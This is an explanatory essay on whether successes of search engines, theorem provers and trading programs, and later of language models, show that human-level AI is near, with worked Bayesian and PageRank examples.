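# Whether human-level AI is far away: the evidence from search engines, theorem provers and automated trading

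## What the question compares: search engines, theorem provers, trading programs and human minds

Human-level AI is a machine that can do nearly all human intellectual work about as well as humans do. People have expected one since engineers built the first computers in the 1940s. Early forecasts often put it about twenty years away. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) noted that the expected date had since slipped by about a year every year, so many futurists still thought it was a couple of decades away.

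Meanwhile, programs overtook humans at one task after another. Search engines, automated theorem provers and high-frequency trading programs often come up in arguments about how far away human-level AI is. Some people take their success as a sign that much of the progress needed for human-level AI has already been made. Others reply that each program uses methods that suit only its own task, so its success is little evidence of progress on other tasks.

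A narrow system is a program built for one kind of task and useless outside it. The usual example is a chess program, which, as Bostrom put it, "plays chess; it can do no other." A special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor was enough to play chess well, although in the late 1950s several experts had thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellect, because strong play seemed to require abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of the opponent's thinking.

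General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and is separate from how well a machine does any of them. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science writer George Musser contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Human-level AI needs both breadth and skill. Much of the industry calls roughly the same goal "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but people use the term so loosely that, by Musser's account, some older definitions were met years ago and others still have not been.

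### How the definition moves the answer

The term "human level" is ambiguous. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a guide to Bostrom's book, noted that it doesn't specify whether a machine must match a human at any price or at the price of hiring a human, or which humans it must match at which tasks. If the measure is the share of people whose old jobs machines have taken over, farm machinery reached human level long ago, because almost everyone used to farm. Grace also pointed out that if a machine must be at least as good as a human at every mental skill, it will be far better than humans at many of them by the time it catches up on the last one, so the first "human-level" machine might look very superhuman.

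Later definitions close some of these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) limits the cost of running the system to five times that of the equivalent human labor, and sets the skill threshold at the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Todd argues in *Do we already have AGI?* that beating randomly selected people is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists for most jobs.

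In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) chose a different reference point, the well-educated adult. They split human cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, memory, vision and mathematics, and gave each a weight of 10%. A program that did mathematics perfectly and could do nothing else would score 10%. OpenAI's GPT-5, current in 2025, scored 57%. They deliberately left out physical skills and specialized job knowledge, and they say their score does not predict how much work machines will take over.

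In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model (a neural network that produces text and code). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test. How far away human-level AI was that month depends on which of the following definitions one uses.

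If the goal is a machine that can learn any new task, Astra was close. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores systems on a fixed set of unfamiliar, game-like environments without written instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models that keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. But ARC Prize warns against reading a full score as proof of AGI, and games are a small sample of the new things a person might have to learn.

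If the goal is all intellectual work, the results are more uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer software. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who championed the idea of AGI when it was unfashionable, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he could not do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

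Human-level AI looks much further away if the goal is all paid work, including cooking, nursing and plumbing. Steve Newman writes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026) that nearly all the visible progress has come in work done on a computer, and that robotics has no counterpart to ChatGPT that outsiders can try. Startups have only begun to test humanoid robots in homes, and the experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years.

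A small change of wording can move a forecast by decades. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some questions were about machines that do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others were about the full automation of labor. The researchers gave the first milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, according to the follow-up survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the second a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years, or by about 2138. One would expect the two dates to be similar, since jobs consist of tasks.

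### What the three programs do

A search engine finds web pages relevant to a query. Software called a crawler follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. From these copies the engine builds a search index, a table that lists the pages containing each word. When someone enters a query, the engine looks up the words in the index instead of reading the web again. A ranking function, which is a formula or model that decides the order of the results, then sorts the matching pages by clues such as how many other pages link to them. The engine can cover billions of pages and pick ten of them in under a second, which no human could do. Matching and sorting pages this way does not require the engine to understand them as a reader would.

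An automated theorem prover looks for a proof of a stated theorem without human help. The user writes the axioms and the theorem in a formal language, and the program applies rules of inference until it reaches the theorem or runs out of time. The crudest method is to try every combination. In Bostrom's example of a system with five axioms and one rule, finding a five-line proof this way means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, which is easy, but a fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no supercomputer could get through. Practical provers therefore depend on heuristics, rules of thumb about which steps to try first. Where these work, a prover is more persistent and exact than a human, because it can run through millions of steps without error. Chip manufacturers routinely use such programs to verify circuit designs before production.

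A high-frequency trading program places and cancels orders on an exchange within fractions of a second. It monitors the order book, which lists standing offers to buy and sell by price and time of arrival, and tries to profit from tiny price movements. For instance, if a share's price rises on one exchange, the program may buy it on another before sellers there change their offers. Its advantage over humans is speed. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, while these programs compete over milliseconds. At that scale, the travel time of light through optical fiber matters, and firms pay to put their computers near the exchange. According to Bostrom, high-frequency traders accounted for more than half of the shares traded on US markets, though their programs did not need much intelligence to do so. He describes the programs behind the Flash Crash of 2010, when US markets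 plunged and recovered within minutes, as neither particularly intelligent nor sophisticated.

### Why these three became the standard examples

Search engines, theorem provers and trading programs all appear in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom surveyed AI as of about 2010 to 2014. The field had been through two "AI winters", periods when money and confidence ran out, and by the end of the 1980s even academics avoided the label. Software that worked helped restore some of the field's standing. These three kinds of program were among the most successful automated systems of those years. They found relevant documents, constructed proofs and judged markets, tasks that had once seemed to require an educated mind. Bostrom called Google's search engine "arguably, the greatest AI system that has yet been built." He also noted that theorem proving was by then so well established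 that hardly anyone still regarded it as AI.

Bostrom concluded that essentially every system in use was narrow. He added that many contained parts, such as classifiers, planners and search algorithms, that might one day serve in a general system, so people on both sides of the argument can cite the chapter. His forecast for the board game Go shows how quickly such judgments age. He thought that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at their recent rate, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017.

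The chapter names an ability that the successful programs of the time lacked: understanding ordinary language as well as an adult does. Bostrom reports a common view that this ability is AI-complete, meaning that only a system that could also do everything else a human mind does would have it. He wrote in 2014, when a machine with that ability was a distant prospect, that anyone who built one would in all likelihood either have human-level AI already or be "a very short step" from it.

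### One kind of machine for all three tasks

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and code. In the first stage of training, the network guesses the next word of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct word more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. This takes more than grammar, since it is hard to predict the next word of a chemistry lesson without some grasp of chemistry. The model is often then trained by trial and error, in which it attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

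An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The model writes a command, other software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the well-educated-adult standard does not settle whether an AI must be able to act or whether good answers to prompts are enough.

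Since the early 2020s, companies and researchers have applied such models to all three older tasks. Agents now search the web, read what they find and write up an answer. OpenAI lists online research among Astra's ordinary uses. In mathematics, OpenAI announced a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of Astra's release. Researchers have also given language models trading accounts to manage, but these models are only loosely comparable to the older trading programs. A language model typically takes seconds to compose an answer, so it can decide what to buy and sell but cannot compete on trades decided in milliseconds.

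In 2014, search engines, theorem provers and trading programs were separate machines with little in common. One could ask only what the three showed about general intelligence, and someone could always reply that each relied on its own special trick. That reply is harder to give when one kind of machine does all three jobs, and the question becomes what this overlap shows about general intelligence.

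The fact that one kind of machine can now do all these jobs may show less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, the results may come from several machines of that kind rather than one. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The AGI Society cautions against crediting a single system with what several have done between them. Second, the new machines also rely on older, narrow systems, which then deserve part of the credit. An agent that looks something up usually sends its query to a search engine, and a model that writes a formal proof can pass it to a proof assistant, software in which a computer checks every step.

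The evidence on this question includes theoretical arguments about what success at one task implies for others, the record of search engines and trading programs in everyday use, and controlled tests of language models at searching and trading. Mathematics provides machine-checked proofs, whose correctness is not a matter of opinion. Broad tests cover many different abilities, including those that remain hard for machines. Surveys, forecasts and market prices record what people expect.

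## Arguments about what success at one task shows

When a program beats humans at a task, the result may be strong or weak evidence about how far away human-level AI is. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the strength depends on how much more or less likely the result would be if human-level AI were near than if it were far away.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that human-level AI is near, say within ten years, and a 70% chance that it is far. A program then succeeds at a task that only humans could do before. The person thinks this success was 90% likely if human-level AI is near and 60% likely if it is far. Out of 100 worlds that fit these beliefs, human-level AI is near in 30, and the program succeeds in 27 of those. It is far in the other 70, and the program succeeds in 42 of those. The program therefore succeeds in 69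 worlds, and human-level AI is near in 27 of them, so the person should raise their estimate from 30% to 39% (27/69).

If the success had only a 10% chance in worlds where human-level AI is far, the program succeeds in 7 of those 70 worlds instead of 42. Human-level AI is then near in 27 of the 34 worlds with a success, or 79%. The same success now raises the probability that human-level AI is near by about five times as many percentage points.

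The difference comes from the chance of a shortcut, a method that works on this task without helping much on others. If human-level AI is far away, a program can succeed only by using a shortcut, so the 60% or 10% is roughly the chance that one exists and that someone has found it. Nobody can measure this chance directly, and most arguments about narrow successes are disagreements about how high it was.

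With the same numbers and a 60% chance of a shortcut, the program fails in 3 of the near worlds and 28 of the far ones. A failure would therefore cut the probability from 30% to about 10%, a larger change than the success produced. When narrow programs can often do a task, a machine's failure at it is stronger evidence than its success.

Several successes count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Three independent successes, each 90% likely if human-level AI is near and 60% likely if it is far, would raise the probability that it is near from 30% to 59%. But search engines, theorem provers and trading programs all benefited from the same fast processors and cheap memory. Someone who already knows that fast hardware made one of them possible should treat the other two as weaker evidence.

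### Special tricks and the pressure to broaden

Chess is the standard example of a shortcut. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula its builders had tuned for chess. According to a comment in Grace's reading group, Kasparov claimed to have seen real intelligence and creativity in some of its moves, so even an expert may misjudge a machine from its play. Another participant noted that game programs get much of their strength from knowledge that humans put into them. He suggested a harder test, in which a program gets the rules of an arbitrary game and has to play it well.

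*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* treats chess as typical of progress in AI, which came in narrow areas even though researchers had general intelligence in mind from the beginning. The program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, for example, did so without general intelligence.

One reply is that narrow projects broaden. A search engine that understood the pages it indexes would give better answers, and a trading program that could read the news would make better trades, so the companies that own them have a strong reason to make them more general. Tyler, in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies*, expected the first superintelligent machines to come from a large organization with a specific mission, most likely a search company, an investment firm or a security service such as the NSA. These organizations have the money, the staff and the motive, and although their problems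 look narrow, solving them very well takes a lot of breadth. He compared this broadening to a wedge, which has to be narrow at the tip to get in. Tyler also thought it an advantage that these organizations' machines do work no human could do, because human labor is cheap and a machine that competes with it directly has to be good at what brains are good at.

Ray Kurzweil made a more technical version of the prediction in 2005. He forecast that narrow AI would "continue to become less narrow" as engineers refined their methods and combined them into larger systems (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026).

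Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to want a general system, but it does not make one possible. It may even lead companies away from building one. A trading firm that can earn more by reacting a millisecond faster, for example, has little need for a program that can read. In a companion talk, *The Driving Problem*, Tyler conceded that playing Go and playing the stock market look mostly like distractions if the core problem is to build a machine that designs machines better than humans do. He wrote that the most profitable paths seem to be the least direct routes to that goal.

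Tyler's forecast about organizations has held up fairly well. Researchers at Google, a search company, published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. But OpenAI had neither a search engine nor a trading business when it built its first language models. Researchers also made general programs by training a new kind of system on text of every sort, rather than by gradually extending the older programs, and companies then attached the new systems to their search engines. The organizations therefore broadened more than their programs did, which gives little support to the idea that the narrow programs were already part of the way to human-level AI.

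### A test from mathematics

By 2013 AI's successes included chess, web search, machine translation, speech recognition and driverless cars. Someone could accept all of these and still think they had solved only a small part of the problem of general intelligence. On this view, each combined brute-force computation with algorithms that humans had written for that one task, whereas a general intelligence could devise the algorithm itself.

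Defenders of the field agreed that most machine learning papers were irrelevant to general intelligence, but argued that it was enough if a few mattered. They also disputed that the methods were so specific. Much of the method for interpreting sentences came from general statistics, they said, so a researcher could build a program to do it without having taken a linguistics course.

Skeptics needed to name a success that would change their minds, and one candidate was a program that could find proofs of the Sylow theorems, results about groups that Ludwig Sylow published in 1872. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Some of these rotations form a smaller group by themselves, such as the three around one of the cube's long diagonals (counting the rotation by zero degrees). The size of a smaller group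 always divides the size of the whole group, but in some groups, not every divisor is the size of a smaller group.

The Sylow theorems say which sizes must occur. Split 24 into its largest power of 2, which is 8, and its largest power of 3, which is 3. The theorems imply that the cube's rotations contain smaller groups of 8 and of 3. They also restrict how many there are. The number of groups of size 3 must divide 8 and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it can only be 1 or 4. (It is 4, one for each long diagonal.)

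The proofs take about a page, but they need an idea. One proof involves taking every set of operations of the right size, tracking how the group shuffles these sets among themselves, and finding the smaller group by counting, an approach that nothing in the theorem suggests. Brute force would take far too long, so the skeptics thought a program would need something like a mathematician's insight to find such a proof.

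That looked distant at the time. In April 2013 the mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers described a program he had written with Mohan Ganesalingam that could solve only problems mathematicians would call routine. The program was not representative of the field, because the project aimed to produce proofs that humans can read easily. Other programs could already prove many theorems in plane geometry, but they could use a shortcut. Replacing the points with coordinates turns each theorem into an equation that a computer can check by algebra. A proof of the Sylow theorems seemed a better test because nobody knew of a similar shortcut for them.

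Critics objected that the test came too late to be useful. If a program that could invent such proofs would already be close to human-level AI, anyone who demanded one would have to deny all progress until the work was almost finished. The critics preferred intermediate milestones, such as beating the Go champion or building one program that could play many games. The skeptics answered that progress since 1955 could be large and still be small compared with the progress still needed.

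People also disagreed about whether mathematical ingenuity would be among the last human abilities that AI achieved. Some expected it to be, because few humans have it and it tends to go with other kinds of cleverness. On that view, the weakness of theorem provers in 2013 was very little evidence about how far away human-level AI was, since they would remain weak until shortly before it arrived. Others pointed out that one could have said the same of chess. Evolution shaped vision and movement over hundreds of millions of years, but it never selected anyone for proving theorems. Humans may therefore be quite bad at mathematics compared with what is possible, and a machine that overtakes them need not be very impressive. The mathematician Mikhail Gromov remarked that anyone's brain immediately recognizes the fivefold symmetry of a starfish, whatever its size, shape or color, and that this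 exceeds the mathematical ability of the greatest geniuses.

The strength of this evidence depends on whether machines master mathematics late or early relative to other human abilities. If mathematics comes late, a machine that is good at it leaves little doubt that human-level AI is near. If it comes early, machines could be superb mathematicians while human-level AI is still far off, so their success is much weaker evidence. But unlike playing chess, writing a proof is closely related to writing a program. A machine that excels at mathematics could help to build its successors, so its success might bring human-level AI closer even if it is poor evidence that human-level AI was already close.

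Language models have since proved far harder theorems than Sylow's. The original test also no longer works, because a model trained on algebra textbooks can reproduce the proof from memory. Earlier provers did not learn from text, so nobody had to consider this shortcut.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onward, thought the field kept making the same mistake, which he called the first-step fallacy. When a program did something impressive in a simplified setting, its builders took this as the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought progress always stopped at common sense, the ordinary knowledge that people use without noticing. The computer scientist Melanie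 Mitchell listed a version of the fallacy first among the four in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

Dreyfus's monkey shows that getting higher is not always progress toward the Moon, but early steps can still be progress. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuel rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 meters, no higher than a tall tree, and the rockets that took people to the Moon relied on the same principle. An observer who measured only height could not have told the rocket from the monkey. The observer would also need to know how each got up there and whether the method still works at greater heights. Dreyfus's point is therefore a good reason to ask about the method behind a success, but it can't show whether any particular machine's method leads to human-level AI.

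Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and doubt the common picture of a single path from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. That picture requires ranking minds by overall intelligence, which would mean dividing all mental work into types of task, weighting each type and combining the scores. Different choices would give very different rankings, and no choice is clearly right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be what they call "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than most humans at others, with occasional errors that hardly any human would make.

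People read too much into a machine's success because, among humans, a high score on an intelligence test may go with a broader set of abilities. But that is a correlation within one species, and a language model can score above the human average on the same test without having those other abilities. Critics often cite a machine's silly mistakes on easy questions, but if its strengths and weaknesses come in unfamiliar combinations, neither a silly mistake nor a brilliant answer shows whether it has general intelligence.

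A long run of narrow successes can also make people harder to persuade. *Will AGI surprise the world?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, predicting that the public will see no difference between the latest breakthrough and Deep Blue's win over Kasparov. The opposite habit is to redefine "AI" after every success, as in a remark attributed to the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." People with either habit have stopped asking how the machine succeeded.

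### AI-complete tasks

If a task could be done only with human-level general intelligence, success at it would show that a system had that intelligence. Such a task is called AI-complete, and Bostrom reported that the label had been applied to understanding ordinary language as well as an adult does.

The name imitates "NP-complete", a computer science term with an exact meaning. NP is a class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A problem in this class is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving them all. Engineers use such translations to turn scheduling or circuit problems into logic puzzles, which they then solve with a specialized program.

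No one has produced a comparable translation for language. People call a task AI-complete mostly because every program so far has failed at it and because it seems to draw on everything a person knows. Experts once thought of chess in much the same way. But every program may have failed at a task only because nobody has found the right method, and that method may be useless for other tasks.

Even among NP-complete problems, methods carry over less than the definition suggests. The translations between problems preserve exact solutions, but a nearly correct solution to one problem can become a worthless solution to another. Fast programs can fill a knapsack with almost the most valuable load it can hold, but there is probably no fast method that reliably comes anywhere near finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a big network. Yet a single technique gives the best known approximations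 for a whole family of problems that involve satisfying as many conditions as possible. Researchers have to check case by case whether a method carries over, and this is likely to be true of mental abilities too.

For years the boundary of what machines could do seemed to be roughly where the idea of AI-completeness would put it. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said in 2014 that search engines had far surpassed humans at recalling relevant facts and pages but still had far to go on deeper question answering. Language models have since closed much of that gap. They discuss ordinary and technical subjects fluently, while robots still can't do most housework. If this counts as understanding language, then understanding language was not AI-complete in the strict sense, or at least the remaining step to general ability was longer than Bostrom expected.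 Anyone who replies that the models don't really understand needs a test of understanding other than the ability to do everything else. Otherwise the claim that language is AI-complete is true by definition and predicts nothing.

### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec noticed that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, although people tend to assume that what is hard for them is hard in general. It was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, quoted by Bostrom, similarly remarked that AI had succeeded at nearly everything that requires "thinking" but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking".

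Moravec later illustrated the idea with a landscape of human competence, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. The height of the ground stands for how good humans are at something. Arithmetic and rote memorization are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computing power is a slowly rising flood. Writing in 1998, Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks by about 2048.

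The usual explanation is evolutionary. Abilities that were important for survival, like seeing and walking, feel effortless because evolution selected for them over a very long time. Arithmetic feels hard because brains are poorly suited to it, so even a simple machine can do better. Estimates from the early 2010s fit this explanation well. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that Aaron Dollar, who works on robotic hands, said in 2014 that his subfield had covered less than 1% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, though he had noticed it speeding up.

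Moravec's paradox is a reason not to use human effort as a guide when estimating the chance of a shortcut to human-level AI. Search, theorem proving and fast trading all depend on memory, exactness and speed, where humans are weak, so success at these tasks was likely whether human-level AI was near or far. By the same logic, a robot that could clear a table in a stranger's kitchen would deserve more attention than such an easy task for humans seems to merit.

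Moravec's picture has a single water level, but progress has been less even. In 2014 Grace listed recognizing objects in photographs among the things that are easy for humans and hard for machines, and machines became good at it within a few years. Conversation seems closer to Moravec's peak of social interaction than to the foothills, but machines became good at it well before they became good at housework. The paradox is also mainly about tasks where humans and machines differ most. It yields no prediction for the many tasks that are easy for both or hard for both.

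### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a program perform well without making it intelligent. They can write their own knowledge of a task into the program or give it practically unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, across a range of tasks that differ from what it has already seen.

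If two programs play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's definition, provided that both started with the same built-in knowledge. If the first program's designers had given it a strategy for the game, its skill after ten games would not be evidence of intelligence.

Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, distinguishes several degrees of generalization. A system with local generalization can handle variations of a single task that its designers anticipated. Broad generalization extends to surprises across a category of related tasks, and extreme generalization covers all tasks within human experience. By this standard, search engines, theorem provers and trading programs of the older kind are all near the bottom. For example, a ranking function can handle a query that no one has typed before, but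 it cannot do bookkeeping.

Humans are not fully general either. Chollet notes that people are good at finding short routes through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, and that they can hardly think in four dimensions. Yampolskiy quotes a thought experiment in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun imagines a device that shuffles the million or so fibers of a baby's optic nerve into a fixed random order. No information would be lost, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain relies on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. So humans also rely on something like special tricks, but theirs cover a much larger set of tasks.

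Measuring how efficiently a system learns makes shortcuts harder to hide, and this idea led Chollet to create the ARC-AGI benchmarks. But human-level AI may not require efficient learning. An employer who wants a tax return done doesn't need to care whether the machine saw a hundred returns in training or a hundred million. If developers could train a system to do every kind of intellectual work with enough data, it would meet the definition of human-level AI without being intelligent in Chollet's sense. Whether they can do that depends on how many kinds of work there are, how often new ones appear, and whether there are examples to train on.

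### The same dispute about language models

Language models have changed the examples in this debate more than the arguments. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks the old objection that success at one task doesn't show general intelligence no longer applies. Sloan argues that every landmark system from the early neural networks to AlphaGo had one purpose, whereas language models came out of training able to do things nobody had trained them for. Sloan considers this general intelligence and thinks people should move on to new questions. If shortcuts explain what such a model can do, it must use a great many of them.

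Reed (2026), a skeptic, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems become good at whatever they get to practice, without any single general ability improving. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for training. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. This looks to Reed like progress made by fixing failures one at a time. He also cites as evidence that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam when it could not come close to practicing law.

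Reed argues that models have succeeded at programming because the internet includes code itself, so a model that learns to predict the text is learning to do the work. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these, he says, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion. Claude, Anthropic's language model, could write persuasively about the game but wasn't much good at it. Simulated practice does not solve the problem if the simulation doesn't grade the work accurately. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Reed concludes that models will master most jobs only after companies have used them in those jobs.

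Tsvi makes a more basic objection in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate that took place after the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. He says that people who expect human-level AI soon see models succeed at more and more tasks and infer that they will soon succeed at truly novel ones, but rarely say what justifies the inference. In his view, a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an immense search and which people mostly don't know. He gives three reasons to think that the models of the time lacked these ideas: they did poorly on novel and creative tasks, they needed far more data than a human does, and a human who knew everything they knew could have done much more with it.

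His opponent, Abram, agreed with much of this at the time. When he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible argument that assumed what it was supposed to prove. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that this part of the case no longer holds. Tsvi's other two reasons do not depend on this part.

Abram's main reply is that each limit so far has come from a training method and not from the machines themselves. A model that only imitates text can't be expected to go far beyond what humans write. Training on human ratings raises the limit to what humans can recognize as good, which is more than they can produce. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, the model can go beyond human judgment. On data, he points to the BabyLM Challenge, where researchers trained models on about as much language as a human learns from and matched GPT-2,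 OpenAI's 2019 model. GPT-2 is much weaker than today's models, so the result shows only that the amount of data a model needs depends partly on its design.

Another participant in the debate worried that AI developers were playing whack-a-mole, fixing one shortcoming only to find the next. Abram accepted the comparison but did not think it helped the skeptics, since developers who fail can try again. They also don't need to fix everything themselves, because models can take over the fixing if they become good enough at AI research. Reed would answer that a model can't practice a job for which no data exist, however many AI researchers are working on it.

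These views make different predictions. If models improve one patch at a time, training on more kinds of tasks should help mainly with those tasks. If a general ability is growing, scores should also rise on tasks unlike anything in the training data. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games count against the strictest version of the patch theory. For most other tasks, only the developers know what their models were trained on, so outsiders can't run the comparison and can't easily judge how likely it is that a model used a shortcut.

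## Search engines in use

The methods of early web search engines are public and simple enough to work through by hand, so anyone can see what shortcut they took. A classic engine works in four steps: crawling, indexing, matching and ranking. It finishes the first two before anyone types a query.

The crawler has to keep revisiting old pages because they change, and the search index has to change with them. The index entry for "capybara" might list pages 3, 8 and 20, and the entry for "diet" might list pages 8, 11, 20 and 31.

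When someone searches for "capybara diet", the engine goes through the lists for both words and keeps the numbers that appear on both, here 8 and 20. The lists are in numerical order, so one pass is enough.

The last step is ranking, since a common query can match millions of pages. An early method, which the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones published in 1972, gives rare words more weight. A standard weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose an index has a billion pages, of which 100,000 contain "capybara" and 10 million contain "diet". With logarithms to base 10, "capybara" has a weight of 4 and "diet" a weight of 2, while a word that appeared on every page would have 0. A page that uses "capybara" twice and "diet" once scores 10, ahead of a page with the reverse counts, which scores 8.

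Word counts are a poor measure of a page's quality, and a page's owner can inflate them by repeating popular words. In *Larry Page*, a 2000 interview by the Academy of Achievement, the Google co-founder recalled that a search for "Stanford" used to return random pages that mentioned Stanford. He had been collecting the web's links since late 1995, at first without a search engine in mind. About 10,000 pages linked to Stanford's home page, and he wanted a way to choose ten of them to show. When he used his method to rank universities, they came out in the order he expected.

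### Ranking pages by their links

The method became PageRank. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), described a prototype of Google that covered at least 24 million pages and made heavy use of the links between them. PageRank gives a page a high score if pages with high scores link to it:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (PR(q₁)/L(q₁) + PR(q₂)/L(q₂) + …)

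Here q₁, q₂ and so on are the pages that link to page p, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and N is the total number of pages. The damping factor d is usually 0.85. One way to read the formula is to imagine someone who clicks on a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time this person spends there. (Brin and Page wrote the first term as 1 − d, which makes every score N times as large but leaves the order the same.)

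Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. Then (1 − d)/N is 0.15/3, or 0.05, and the scores have to satisfy three equations:

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)

PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2

PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so the computer starts with equal scores and recalculates all of them until they stop changing.

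| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| Round 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| Round 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A scores almost twice as much. A's link comes from C, which has the highest score and links only to A, while B's link comes from A and carries only half of A's contribution.

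The engine can carry out these steps without knowing what a page means. If someone replaced every word on the web and in the query with a number, always using the same number for the same word, the engine would return the same pages in the same order. The understanding came from the people who had read the pages and linked to those they thought worth pointing to. PageRank added up their judgments. Relying on these judgments would have worked just as well if human-level AI had been centuries away, so the success of classic search was very weak evidence that human-level AI was near.

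### From matching words to writing answers

For its first decade, Google improved its ranking largely by hand. The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008) summarizes an account by Anand Rajaraman, who had talked to Google's Peter Norvig. Google paid many people to rate the results for randomly chosen queries, and engineers used the ratings to compare ranking formulas.

A developer also needs such ratings to train a program to rank pages, and Google had trained one. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008) quotes Rajaraman's report that the best learned model was as good as the hand-tuned formula on Google's own measures, and sometimes better. Google still used the formula, and Norvig suggested two reasons. The experts who had written it believed they could do better than a learned model, which he called hubris. The search team also worried that a learned model might fail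 catastrophically on searches very different from its training data. According to KDnuggets (2008), a data mining newsletter, Google ran the learned model in parallel without fully trusting it. Rajaraman asked whether anyone could trust such models to fly planes or trade shares if Google would not trust them to rank web pages.

RankBrain, which Google disclosed in 2015, was a learned system that helped to rank live results. It turned words and phrases into lists of numbers, with similar lists for expressions used in similar ways. This let the engine connect a query to a page that put the same thing in different words, which word matching could not do. It was most useful for queries Google had never seen before, which by the company's count made up about 15% of the daily total. The 2008 team had expected a learned model to fail on these queries.

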